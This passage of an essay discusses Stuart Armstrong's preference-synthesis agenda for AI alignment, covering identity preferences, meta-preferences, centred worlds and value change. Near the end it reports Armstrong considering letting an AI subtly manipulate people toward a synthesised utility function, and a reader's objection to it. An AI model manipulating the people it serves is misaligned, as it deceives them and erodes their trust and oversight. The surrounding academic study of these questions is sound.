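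One explanation is that people form their preferences when they need them, based on whatever the question makes prominent. Asking people for a price draws their attention to the prizes, which are also in dollars. On this view, people may have no settled preference before they are asked.

But reversals are stronger evidence against using prices to measure preferences than against comparing pairs. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman added choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money to separate real cycles in preference from inconsistent pricing. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from cycles. Most occurred because people overpriced the riskier bet. This is a reason to be careful with methods that measure strength of preference by how much people say they would pay, such as the one Whitfill and Slocum used with annotators.

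Comparing two options sometimes changes which one people value more. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the undamaged dictionary, about $24 on average against $20. People who saw both offered $27 for the one with the torn cover and $19 for the other. Hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

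In this case the comparison probably improved people's judgement, because the number of entries matters in a dictionary. Comparing won't always help, though. Two televisions may look different side by side in a shop, and the buyer may pay extra for a difference they will never notice at home. A list of pairs would record a strong preference for the better picture, even if the buyer would enjoy watching either television equally.

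### What the person had in mind

Armstrong can accept much of this, because he ties each preference to the mental model in which the person made the comparison. Charlie Steiner, who liked Armstrong's proposal more than most similar ones, suspected that this step hides much of the difficulty. An AI would have to infer the mental model as well as the preference, which would require something like the ordinary human skill of explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and wishes.

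Steiner doubted that an AI would pick up this skill just by learning to predict people. Human values belong to a level of description more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI rewarded only for accurate predictions has a reason to describe people at a lower level, such as the behaviour of cells, where the person's own concepts may not appear.

Two people might both say they want to stay healthy. One cares about health in the everyday sense, and would be happy to become a cyborg if that kept them well. The other cares about preserving the body and organs they have. With today's medicine, they might answer every question the same way. Their answers would differ only when new technology arrived, and an AI that had recorded their earlier answers but not their concepts of health would have to guess what each of them preferred.

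A reader replied that every learning system has to generalise from examples, so anyone who builds a very capable AI will have to solve this problem anyway. The system could list all the reasonable ways of extending a person's answers, invent cases where they disagree, and ask about those, such as by asking our two health-conscious people about cyborgs. Steiner answered that people give unreliable answers about remote situations, sometimes to protect their self-image. If the AI asks about whatever it is most uncertain about, it may put the hardest questions to people who are poor at answering them, and then treat the answers as strong evidence.

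The two agreed that a list of past comparisons is not enough, but differed on whether additional, well-chosen comparisons can replace an understanding of what the person meant. Another reader of the agenda thought that a person has no "actual preferences" for an AI to check its utility function against, because the function exists only in the AI's model of the person. Armstrong replied that this is one reason he talks about synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

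### The reasons behind a preference

Even if we know what someone pictured, we may not know why they preferred it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a preference is a thin notion because it only places one option above another, which could reflect a habit of choosing, a liking or a considered judgement. The concepts people reason with, such as beauty, humour and health, are thick, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. According to the paper, people construct their preferences from such values, and a system that knows only the preferences can't reliably extend them to new options in ways the person would endorse.

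The paper argues against the reply that a utility function can include values as features, by scoring each option for helpfulness, beauty, and so on, and adding up the scores. It objects that values can't simply be read off an option. Judging whether an action was helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, one has to compare it with everything already known in its field.

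The paper therefore proposes to model decisions in three stages. Suppose someone is deciding whether to leave a democracy where they risk poverty for a country that offers material security but no political freedom. First they evaluate the options by each value separately, and find that staying is better for freedom and leaving is better for security. Then they try to weigh these evaluations against each other in the circumstances, which may not produce a preference. Finally they decide what to do. People don't have to go through all three stages every time, because they can rely on habit or earlier conclusions.

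Armstrong's method is closer to this than it first appears, because his partial preferences are often about one value at a time and his weights serve as the second stage. His agenda also relies on reasons in places. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect to become happy and respected, Armstrong would record the wishes for happiness and respect. If the expectation is mistaken, the AI should steer them away from the date. A comparison between only dating and not dating would have led it to encourage the date.

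A defender of pairwise comparison can say that reasons matter only if they affect how someone ranks outcomes. Suppose one person is honest out of respect for others and another out of fear of being caught. They may make the same choices for years, but they will disagree about a lie that nobody could discover. Asking each of them to compare the outcome where they tell that lie with the outcome where they don't would reveal the disagreement. If two people ranked all possible outcomes the same way, a difference in their reasons would not lead an AI to serve them differently.

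This reply succeeds in principle, but it assumes a complete list. The paper points out that a list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would be enormous and give almost no guidance in situations it didn't cover. Anyone with a shorter list has to choose which pairs to ask about, and they would think to ask about the undetectable lie only if they already suspected a difference in reasons. Reasons, unlike a number, also let a person see why the AI made a trade-off on their behalf and object to it.

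A person can value something without knowing how to identify it. A reader of Armstrong's agenda said he valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell which physical systems have them, so he couldn't see how to extend this preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong classed this as a problem of connecting human concepts to the world, separate from combining preferences, and agreed that the machine learning of the time could not solve it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that language models may now supply part of the answer, since they have learned roughly how people use evaluative words. It adds that language models would be poor models of people on their own.

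Joe Edelman and his colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute have tried asking people about their values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman, describes a method in which a chatbot asks people how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to in making such a choice and summarises their answer on a card. Participants then see pairs of cards and say whether someone in that situation who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. These judgments form a network that the paper calls a moral graph.

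Five hundred Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and about 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. These figures measure how people felt about the process, so they don't show whether the graph predicts people's considered choices better than ordinary comparisons would.

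In 2025 Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Lowe, Klingefjord and others extended the argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They criticise preference orderings and utility functions for failing to separate lasting values from passing wants, and free text, such as a list of written principles, for having too little structure to support reasoning about new cases. They propose "thick models of value" that would separate values from wants and support such reasoning. The moral graph already gives some idea of what such a model could look like. It still depends on pairwise comparisons, but people compare two values in a described situation, with the content of each value written out for them.

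## Whether values about oneself fit the framework

Armstrong uses an example about black holes to separate identity preferences from preferences about the world. Someone might want to understand black holes personally. They might also want humanity to understand them, and want a theory that lets engineers draw energy from one. If a physicist in another country works out the theory, the last two wants are satisfied, but the person still doesn't understand black holes.

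Some identity preferences are purely internal, such as wanting to be satisfied with life. Others are mostly about behaviour, such as wanting to be an honourable friend. Armstrong's utility function therefore depends on the state of the person as well as the state of the world. He could have separated selfish from altruistic preferences, or moral preferences from the rest, but he left most such distinctions for the procedure to learn. He built in the distinction between preferences about oneself and preferences about the world because he thought getting it right was crucial.

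Some identity preferences are about how a person achieved something. Armstrong calls these *gratifications*, and his example is wanting to win a game in a clever or impressive way. Since his outcomes include history, a chess game won by a brilliant sacrifice and one won because the opponent ran out of time are different outcomes, and a player can prefer the first.

It is harder to decide how much of the history to mention. Suppose an AI secretly pays the opponent to fall for the sacrifice. The moves are the same as in a fair game, but most players would think the victory worthless if they found out. A player comparing two kinds of victory is unlikely to think about bribery, so it remains a background variable. Someone who only wants the trophy may not care how they got it, but for gratifications the method can matter more than the result.

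### Adding or balancing

By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world but combines identity preferences differently. For example, he values reducing both poverty and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). He is happy to give each goal a weight and maximise the sum, even if he ends up working on only one, because he would be working where he could do the most good. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would complain if he never read again or was never generous again.

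A weighted sum can easily have that result. Suppose he has ten free hours a week, and an hour of generosity is worth 1.1 and an hour of reading is worth 1. The sum is highest if he spends all ten hours on generosity and never reads. The two cases may differ because other people's work helps to reduce poverty, whereas other people's reading doesn't make him a reader.

He would rather maximise a *smoothed minimum*, which depends mostly on whichever quantity is smaller. If g is the amount of generosity, r is the amount of reading, and both have the same weight, his formula is

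(g × e^−g + r × e^−r) / (e^−g + e^−r).

This is an average in which the smaller number counts for much more. A life with 5 of each scores 5, while a life with 10 of one and none of the other scores less than 0.001. Adding the two numbers would give both lives 10. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong said identity preferences tend to be "more fragile", and that he combines them this way so the person doesn't lose too much on any of them.

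When the two numbers are far apart, raising the higher one can lower the score. With 2 for generosity and 5 for reading, the score is 2.14. If reading rises to 6, the formula gives it so much less weight that the score falls to 2.07, which means that an extra book would make this person's life worse by this measure. Another smoothed minimum, −ln(e^−g + e^−r), avoids this problem because it always rises when either number does.

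A more serious difficulty is that not everyone wants balance in themselves. A teenager might rather be superb at either chess or the violin than fairly good at both, but the smoothed minimum would push them towards the latter. Some people also want balance in the world. They might value both wilderness and cities, and hate the idea of a planet with only one of them. So knowing whether a preference is about oneself isn't enough to decide how to combine it with others.

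Armstrong came to a similar view in *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, where he says that one should copy how people actually make trade-offs rather than decide in advance how they make them. The smoothed minimum is then one possible pattern, in which each preference has strongly diminishing returns. He compares this to the political theorist Brian Barry's idea that we could trade principles such as equity and efficiency as shoppers trade grapes for potatoes. Someone with a cellar full of potatoes will give up more of them for a few grapes than someone who has few potatoes.

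To learn these exchange rates, an AI would have to know what people would give up in situations far from their own. For example, it might need to know how much generosity a keen reader would give up for a novel after ten years without one. People's answers about remote situations are unreliable, as Steiner pointed out about Armstrong's agenda in general. Armstrong expects the AI to smooth out some of the noise in these answers, and he would let a person's general moral principles limit the exchange rates in extreme cases.

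If the AI knew all the exchange rates, it could treat preferences about oneself and preferences about the world in the same way. Armstrong still keeps them apart for two reasons. When the exchange rates are unknown or poorly defined, he thinks adding is a good default for preferences about the world and the smoothed minimum is a good default for preferences about oneself. He also isn't certain that partial preferences can fully capture a person's identity. If they can't, he hopes they could at least be a starting point for a better account of it.

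Exchange rates also matter because of a problem in voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule satisfying a few reasonable conditions can combine several voters' rankings of three or more options without making one voter a dictator. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, studies a similar problem within one person, who might rank options differently as a parent, a scientist and a citizen. These rankings may have gaps, and the person can't compare the values behind them. Binder shows that, under conditions close to Arrow's, we can't even guarantee an overall preference without cycles if we require the identities to share power a little more equally. Armstrong avoids this result only if people have exchange rates between their identities. Someone who can't say how much of their life as a scientist they would give up to be a better parent is in the position Binder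 describes.

### The two robots

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong gives his sorting robot a colleague that does the same job. Before they start, the robot says it doesn't care which of them sorts the objects. Once they are working, however, it strongly prefers to do the next piece of work itself while it has produced less than its colleague. When it has caught up, it doesn't mind who does it.

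Armstrong first represents this by the smaller of the two robots' totals. If the robot has produced 2 units and its colleague 5, one more from the robot raises the minimum to 3, while one more from its colleague leaves it at 2. But the minimum doesn't match his description once the robot catches up. At 5 each, neither robot can raise it alone. When the robot is ahead by 6 to 5, only its colleague can raise it, so the robot should want its colleague to do the next piece of work. Smoothing the minimum makes a unit from either robot equally valuable at 5 each, but at 6 to 5 a unit from the colleague is still worth more.

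The robot's own total plus the smaller of the two totals is a better match. The table shows how much one more unit from each robot adds.

| Robot's total | Colleague's total | Minimum: robot adds 1 | Minimum: colleague adds 1 | Own total plus minimum: robot adds 1 | Own total plus minimum: colleague adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

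On this measure, the robot doesn't mind who does the next piece of work as long as it stays at least level. At 5 each, it still prefers to do the work itself, because otherwise it would fall behind.

Pairs of complete outcomes can express such a preference. Writing the robot's total first, the robot thinks that

- (3, 5) is better than (2, 6),
- (3, 1) is as good as (2, 2),
- (7, 1) is as good as (6, 2),
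- (7, 5) is as good as (6, 6).

But we can't get these judgements by giving each robot's total a value and adding the two values, even if the values have diminishing returns. If we could, the three judgements of equality would mean that the robot's third unit is worth the same as its colleague's second, which is worth the same as the robot's seventh, which is worth the same as the colleague's sixth. So the robot's third unit would be worth as much as its colleague's sixth, but the first judgement in the list is that it is worth more.

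We also can't express the preference as a single comparison that holds for every background. "It is better if I do the next piece of work" is true when the robot is behind and false when it is well ahead, so the totals can't be background variables. Armstrong instead lets the weight of the comparison depend on both totals. He concludes that identity preferences are the same type as other preferences, but more complicated.

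These preferences may be simpler when described in the robot's own terms. The robot's total plus the smaller total equals the work both robots have done, minus the amount by which the robot is behind. For example, at 2 and 5 the robots have done 7 together and the robot is 3 behind, which gives 4. Two partial preferences with fixed weights are enough to produce this result, one for more work and one against being further behind. This works because "how far behind I am" is now a feature the robot compares. Someone who feels they aren't pulling their weight presumably has this feature in mind, so Armstrong's method could find it if it were applied to their mental model and not only to the two totals.

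The robot was also wrong about itself. If Armstrong had asked about its preferences only before work began, he would have recorded that it didn't care who did the work. He would use the robot's meta-preferences, if it has any, to choose between the earlier answer and the later one.

### Which person is "I"

So far, the outcomes have described the robot as "the robot", but it presumably thinks of itself as "I". Philosophers often treat preferences as comparisons between propositions, which are true or false descriptions of the world. One reason to compare descriptions rather than goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone's preference between wood and bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter. But in 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that even a complete description of the world can leave something out.

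Lewis imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world. They know that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. But neither knows which god he is. He can't find out by learning more facts about the world, because he already knows them all.

Now suppose each god hopes to be the one on the tallest mountain. This hope isn't a preference between two worlds, because the world is the same whichever god he turns out to be. A utility function gives that world only one number, so it can't represent his preference.

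Most people know who they are, so naming them in their preferences seems to lose nothing. If Ann wants to understand black holes, we can record that she prefers worlds where Ann understands black holes. But the same problem arises with time. Derek Parfit described a patient who wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether they had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope they had already had the longer one, although that world contains more pain. A week earlier, they would have preferred the shorter operation. Their ranking has reversed, even though neither world's history has changed.

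The usual repair is to use *centred worlds*. A centred world is a world with a marked person and time, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. The god on the coldest mountain can then prefer the centred world that marks his colleague to the one that marks himself. The patient can prefer ten hours of pain before the marked time to one hour after it.

If we allow every marker, there are many more outcomes to rank. Four worlds with two people and three moments in each give 24 centred worlds, and so 276 pairs instead of six. Armstrong can avoid most of these extra comparisons, because he builds a utility function for one person at around one moment. If he is working on Ann's preferences today, he only needs to compare outcomes that mark Ann today. In effect, he can replace "I" with "Ann" and "now" with today's date.

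He would lose some preferences by doing this, such as the hope that one is this god and not that one. Many of the lost comparisons are also hard to interpret. The economist John Harsanyi wanted people to rank the lives of others by imagining themselves in their shoes, and so to compare how well off different people are. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that this ignores the limits of personal identity. For example, if Ann tries to imagine being a medieval monk with none of her memories or attitudes, it isn't clear what would make the person she imagines Ann. (Wanting to become a somewhat different person is more common, and raises problems of its own.)

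Even so, an AI that acts for Ann must interpret "I" in her preferences as referring to Ann. Armstrong wanted a utility function partly because it can move easily from one agent to another. An AI can adopt a ranking of dishes unchanged, but if it did the same with "I want to understand black holes", it would study physics to improve its own understanding rather than Ann's.

If someone made an exact copy of Ann, her name and history would no longer pick out one person. Each of the two could want to be the one who keeps the house, and they would need different markers to express these wishes. Centred worlds let us write down such preferences, but they don't explain why anyone has them.

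### Where selfish values come from

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, took up this question in a 2011 essay called *Where do selfish values come from?* He asked how one could build a selfish agent and suggested three designs.

- The agent cares about its own perceptions.
- The agent has fixed preferences about the world, which include a detailed description of itself from the moment someone creates it.
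- The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

People aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so we can't have started with the design that needs one. The other two designs are unstable, because agents built that way would want to change themselves. Wei Dai shows this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for £100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you £10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, you should want to be someone who pays, since this is worth £4,950 on average. But an agent that narrows its concern with each observation will refuse once it sees tails, because it no longer cares about the version of itself that saw heads. An agent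 that cares about its own perceptions will also refuse.

Perhaps people began with one of the unstable designs and later settled on a fixed description of themselves. A machine in that situation would freeze its current values. But a person might think it had been a mistake to care about fewer and fewer people, and try to undo it. If they restored the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish at all. Wei Dai didn't decide between freezing our values, rewinding them, and leaving the unstable design as it is.

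By default, Armstrong's procedure freezes Ann's preferences as they are at one moment, including any special concern she has for herself. This is a reasonable way to serve Ann as she is now, but it doesn't address the objection that her special concern for herself is a mistake.

### Who makes the choice

Some people care whether they are the one who acts. In his 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen described a guest who arrives at a garden party and notices the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted to sit in it if the host insisted. But if the choice is up to the guest, they will pick another chair, because they don't want to grab the best one.

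If we look only at who ends up sitting where, the guest seems to contradict themselves. Sen calls this the *culmination outcome*. He distinguishes it from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes the process that led there and, in particular, who made the choice. The guest could rank four comprehensive outcomes like this:

1. The host gives them the best chair.
2. The host gives them an ordinary chair.
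3. They take an ordinary chair.
4. They take the best chair.

This is a valid complete ranking. The polite guest in Sen's earlier example cared about which other apples were in the bowl, whereas here the alternatives can stay the same and only the chooser has to change.

The same method works for an identity preference that Armstrong calls "You're not the boss of me!" A teenager was about to tidy their room when a parent told them to, and now the teenager refuses. They may rank a room they tidied unprompted above an untidy room, and an untidy room above one they tidied on command. Armstrong's complete histories can include the command, so the two tidy rooms can belong to different histories.

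It can also work for moral rules about one's own conduct. Many people wouldn't tell a lie to prevent two strangers from lying to each other. If we just count lies, they seem to prefer the worse outcome. If we also record who lies, they can consistently prefer two lies by strangers to one of their own. But if Ann and Bob both have this attitude, they will rank the same worlds differently, because each would rather the other lied. A single ranking of worlds without a marked person can't represent their shared attitude, so they need either separate rankings or a ranking of centred worlds.

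Some people wouldn't lie today even to prevent themselves from telling two lies tomorrow. All three lies would be their own, so recording who lies isn't enough to capture this preference. We would also have to mark which moment is the present and give special importance to lies told now.

In another explanation Sen described, the guest first rules out the best chair because it isn't theirs to take, then chooses the best of the others. The guest makes the same choice under both explanations, but an AI helping them might act differently. It would have a reason to stop the guest from taking the best chair, perhaps by hiding it, if taking it were a bad outcome, but not if the guest were merely following a rule about what they may choose. Telling the two explanations apart requires unusual comparisons, such as whether the guest would prefer to face no temptation at all.

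Who counts as the chooser also becomes unclear when an AI acts for someone. If Ann asks her AI to reserve a seat and it takes the best one, she hasn't grabbed the seat herself, but no host has offered it to her either. If the AI lies to get her a job, she might feel that she has lied. Ann would probably have no opinion about such cases until asked.

### Which values fit, and what it costs

If outcomes include a full history, the framework can capture gratifications and most preferences about who chooses. It can also capture preferences for a balance between traits, as long as we don't insist on adding them up. Hopes about which person one is, or what time it is now, require centred worlds. We can then rank all of these outcomes in pairs, but this takes many more questions.

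If each of eight outcomes could come about in three ways (the person chooses it, someone else chooses it for them, or it happens by chance), there are 24 outcomes. Without further assumptions, the minimum number of questions then rises from 16 to 80.

Most of the extra questions would be unnecessary if the values of different features added up, but that requires preferences about one feature to be independent of the others. In the garden party example they are not, because the guest prefers the best chair if the host chooses and an ordinary chair if the guest chooses. The two robots' totals have the same problem. Values about oneself therefore often violate the assumption that makes it practical to learn a ranking from few comparisons.

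As with Maurice's two ways of staying at home, we have to ask people what they prefer instead of just watching what they choose. The guest can never choose between taking an ordinary chair and having the host assign one, because if the guest could choose, the host wouldn't really be deciding. Each detail we add also makes an apparent contradiction easier to explain away, so we still need Broome's kind of limit, or evidence that the person had the detail in mind.

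Comparing larger outcomes doesn't settle what counts as oneself. Suppose Ann wants to understand black holes, and her AI offers her a brain implant that would let her do so but would also change her memories and personality so much that her friends might not recognise her. The implant would fulfil her wish only if the person who had it were still Ann. We could avoid that question by describing the operation in detail and asking her whether she would prefer to have it. If she has a clear answer, this is an ordinary comparison between two outcomes. But if she has no settled idea of how much she could change and still be herself, her preferences have a gap, which Armstrong's procedure would fill with whatever default its designers had chosen.

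## Preferences about one's own preferences and about changing

The brain implant might trouble Ann partly because of what she would want after the operation. People often have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may wish that cigarettes didn't tempt him, and someone who gives little to charity may wish they cared more about strangers. Armstrong relies on these meta-preferences when a person's comparisons leave something undecided.

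### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that we are persons because we care which of our desires move us to act. He describes two drug addicts who each want the drug and also want to stay off it. One, the unwilling addict, wants his desire to stay off the drug to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has never considered which desire should win. If we only asked them to compare taking the drug with not taking it, both could give the same answer with the same strength. To tell them apart, we would have to ask about the craving itself.

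A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In Frankfurt's example, described in lecture notes from Pomona College, a doctor who treats addicts would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but he doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

In another early account, *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticised economists for giving each person a single preference ordering and expecting it to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done, and actual choices. Sen thought that anyone who had no use for the distinctions between these four things "must be a bit of a fool".

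Sen's alternative was to rank the rankings, which he called a meta-ranking. If a diner can have beef, fish or lentils, there are six strict rankings of the three meals. The diner may rank beef first but prefer to be someone who ranks lentils first. Ranking all six rankings would take up to 15 pairwise comparisons, and Sen didn't insist that people could make them all.

He applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. If each behaved as though they preferred to cooperate whenever the other did, both could end up better off, even by their original preferences. So each has a reason to rank another set of preferences above their own.

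Ji's *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (2025) makes a similar idea precise. In Ji's model, a person likes a preference if they would rather behave as if they held it. For example, someone may value willingly giving up wine for water more than giving up water for wine. Ji's axioms let us infer from such attitudes which ranking of the drinks the person considers ideal.

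### Whether "I want to be more generous" compares outcomes

Armstrong's outcomes include the state of the person, so Ann can compare a world where she is more generous with one where she isn't. But it is hard to hold everything else fixed. If Ann became more generous, she would presumably give more away, so the worlds would differ in more than her motives. If we keep her donations the same, we are asking whether she wants to care more about strangers without doing any more for them, which probably isn't what she meant.

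Suppose Ann has £100. Her wish to spend it on herself has a weight of 5, her wish to give it away has a weight of 4, and her wish to be more generous has a weight of 2. An AI could treat this last wish as a preference about outcomes, worth 2 in any world where Ann has become more generous. It would then have a reason to change Ann, perhaps by encouraging her to volunteer, but it would still spend the £100 on her. Alternatively, it could add the 2 to the weight on giving, raising it to 6, which is more than 5. It would then give the money away without trying to change Ann.

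Armstrong usually gives a desire more weight when the person wants to have it. This suits the unwilling addict, who wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, but it would be wrong for the doctor. If an AI gave more weight to the doctor's desire for the drug because he wants to have that desire, it could buy him some.

### How meta-preferences change the weights

Armstrong sorts a person's preferences into levels, with ordinary preferences at the bottom, preferences about those one level up, and so on. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes him as combining the levels from the top down and updating the procedure after each one. A meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it.

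For example, his sorting robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* cares more about rubes (red cubes) than bleggs (blue eggs), but it has a meta-preference with a weight of 1 for treating them symmetrically. This lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1. Applying the energy-minimising rule to the new weights gives the utilities in the bottom row.

| | Rubes before | Rubes after | Bleggs before | Bleggs after |
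|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight: right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Weight: right bin over floor | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Weight: floor over wrong bin | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Utility of the right bin | 10.46 | 9.84 | 8.60 | 9.22 |

The difference between the two utilities falls by two-thirds. If the meta-preference had a weight of at least 1.5, the weights would meet at their midpoint and both utilities would be 9.53.

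The robot's wish to count only preferences involving the bins works in the same way. Its weight of 2 is subtracted from the weights of the two conveyor belt preferences, which are 2 and 1, so neither has any weight left and the belt drops out of the robot's utility function. The result depends on how one divides up the robot's preferences. A meta-preference with a weight of 2 would reduce a single belt preference from 6 to 4, but it would remove three separate belt preferences of 2 each.

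A meta-preference can also concern the procedure for turning preferences into a utility function. The robot's answers vary when Armstrong rephrases a question, and it might want variable answers to count for less. He subtracts each weight's standard deviation, which measures this variation, and gets utilities of 9 for a rube and 8.40 for a blegg in the right bin. He then averages this utility function with the standard one, using the meta-preference's weight for the first and a default weight for the second. If the two weights are equal, the utilities are 9.42 and 8.81. A designer has to choose the default weight because it doesn't come from the robot.

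Human meta-preferences are often vaguer. *Moral as a preference label* gives the example of people who want the preferences they call "moral" to count for more than selfish ones, though they may be unsure which preferences are moral. Others want rational argument to settle their conflicts. *Toy model #6* points out that people don't always change their minds just because they can't find a flaw in an argument, and that we wouldn't want them to, especially if they aren't good at finding flaws.

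The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict doesn't explain why it should prevail. Armstrong can partly accept this, because his meta-preferences don't automatically override other preferences. For example, a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person. But he still has to explain why a meta-preference with a weight of 1 should shift the weight of another preference by exactly 1.

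A commenter on *A theory of human values* worried that Armstrong's procedure, which uses each person's own meta-preferences to decide their final values, could lock in mistakes before we understand how to do philosophy well. The commenter would worry less if the procedure were applied to someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. Armstrong accepts much of this. He would correct preferences based on false beliefs, but the synthesis of a bigot's preferences would still be bigoted.

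### Preferences that the procedure can't handle

A fixed order of levels leaves no place for preferences that refer to themselves. Armstrong's example is "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which is itself a simple meta-preference. Suppose it starts with a weight of 4 and subtracts its current weight from the starting weight of every simple meta-preference, including itself. Its own weight falls to 0. It then subtracts nothing, so its weight returns to 4, and the cycle repeats forever. A weight of 2 would be consistent, since 4 − 2 = 2, but repeating the calculation from 4 never reaches it.

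A preference that rewards simple meta-preferences in the same way has no consistent weight, because its weight goes from 4 to 8, then 12, and so on. Armstrong thinks some theory of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, could deal with outright paradoxes.

He worries more that people tend to reject values because someone else has imposed them. If an AI told Ann, "This is what you really prefer", she would probably say no. The AI could include her objection and try again, but she might reject the new answer for the same reason. Like a teenager who won't tidy a room on command, she objects to how she got the answer, not necessarily to the answer itself.

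Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the utility function, so that they are more likely to accept it. He also considers letting the AI subtly manipulate people towards the finished function, if we are confident it is safe. One reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function instead, since they might learn from the consequences and would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation.

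People can also have good reasons to refuse. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* rejected any AI that would act on certain values solely because the commenter's current models implied them, since those models could rest on bad information or incoherent philosophy. Someone who refuses for this reason may be right about the synthesis, and an AI that treated the refusal as stubbornness would miss a useful warning.

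Some judgements concern the synthesis as a whole. Armstrong fears a *siren world*, which looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is terrible. He could try to rewrite this fear as an ordinary meta-preference, but he thinks this would lose some of its meaning, particularly since we only partly understand the fear. He concedes that "not all our preferences can best be captured in the partial model formalism".

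The procedure can therefore accept the instruction "give simple preferences more weight", but not "the final utility function should be simple", because the second is a judgement about the result. Armstrong would have the designers check the finished function against a few criteria of this second kind. He admits that they may have to override the person's judgement with their own, because most people have never thought about how to synthesise preferences.

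We could still ask Ann to compare two finished utility functions, as Sen's diner compares two rankings of meals, but she couldn't picture functions that cover every possible world. She could look at what each recommends in a few cases, though a siren world would pass that test.

### Remaining the same person

Armstrong doubts that preferences can fully capture a person's identity, even when they include meta-preferences. He worries that an AI could satisfy humanity's preferences while humanity itself disappeared. His example is Nick Bostrom's *mindless outsourcers*, who hand over more and more of their thinking to automated systems until nothing is left of them.

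Ann could become one by a series of reasonable choices. She lets a program answer routine messages, then choose what she reads, then suggest opinions about it. Each time, she compares her life with and without the extra help, assumes she stays the same person, and prefers the help. As with the grains of sugar in the coffee, no single step seems to matter to who she is, but she might be horrified by the life these steps lead to.

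We can add that judgement to the synthesis. Suppose there are 100 steps, each an improvement with a weight of 1, and Ann also says directly that her original life is better than the final one, with a weight of 20. The energy-minimising rule then makes the final life about 19.9 worse than the original. If her direct judgement has a weight of only 0.5, the final life is about 1.5 better. Armstrong generally lowers the weights of preferences about extreme situations, and the final life is certainly extreme, so the steps could outweigh her direct judgement.

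People may also want to change. Many think of moral growth as part of who they are, but Armstrong's utility function describes what someone wants at or around one moment. Averaging a person's preferences over a longer period would give momentary urges less weight, but would leave more time for the person's values to drift or for someone to manipulate them.

The utility function can allow for some kinds of change, such as Ann becoming more skilled and better informed. She may also hold conditional preferences. For example, she may want to be an anarchist if anarchism makes people flourish most. If she learned that it does, her values would seem to change, although her conditional preference would have stayed the same.

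Even conditional preferences can go wrong if a person misjudges their future tastes. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants an apple today and believes they will want one tomorrow, when in fact they will want an orange. The post gives this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time. In theory, a single assessment would be enough if the person also wanted to be able to follow their future tastes.

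Moral change is harder to allow for than a change in taste, such as getting bored with apples. Armstrong considers a setting that would gradually make people less selfish, but this feels like cheating to him, since they would already know where they were going. The alternative is to let values change freely within certain limits. Someone whose goals change will waste some of the effort they put into the old ones, but Armstrong thinks people might accept this for the sake of a process they value, as a chess player might accept a greater risk of losing to play in a more interesting way. He would build this allowance for change into the procedure from the start, because he doesn't expect the procedure to produce it otherwise.

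### Choosing for a later self

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences whose value we can't know until we have them. Her best-known examples are becoming a vampire and having a first child. Such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise, and it can change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't imagine parenthood well enough to know how much they would value it. They can still say they would rather have a child than not, but they don't know what one of those two outcomes would be like.

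Elizabeth Harman replied that people can learn a lot from those who already have children. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggested treating the unknown value as ordinary uncertainty. If someone has a 60% chance of valuing parenthood at 10 and a 40% chance of valuing it at −5, its expected value is 4, which they can compare with the value of a life without children. They could base the probabilities on studies of similar people. Paul objects that this means choosing one's own future as if it were a stranger's. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become.

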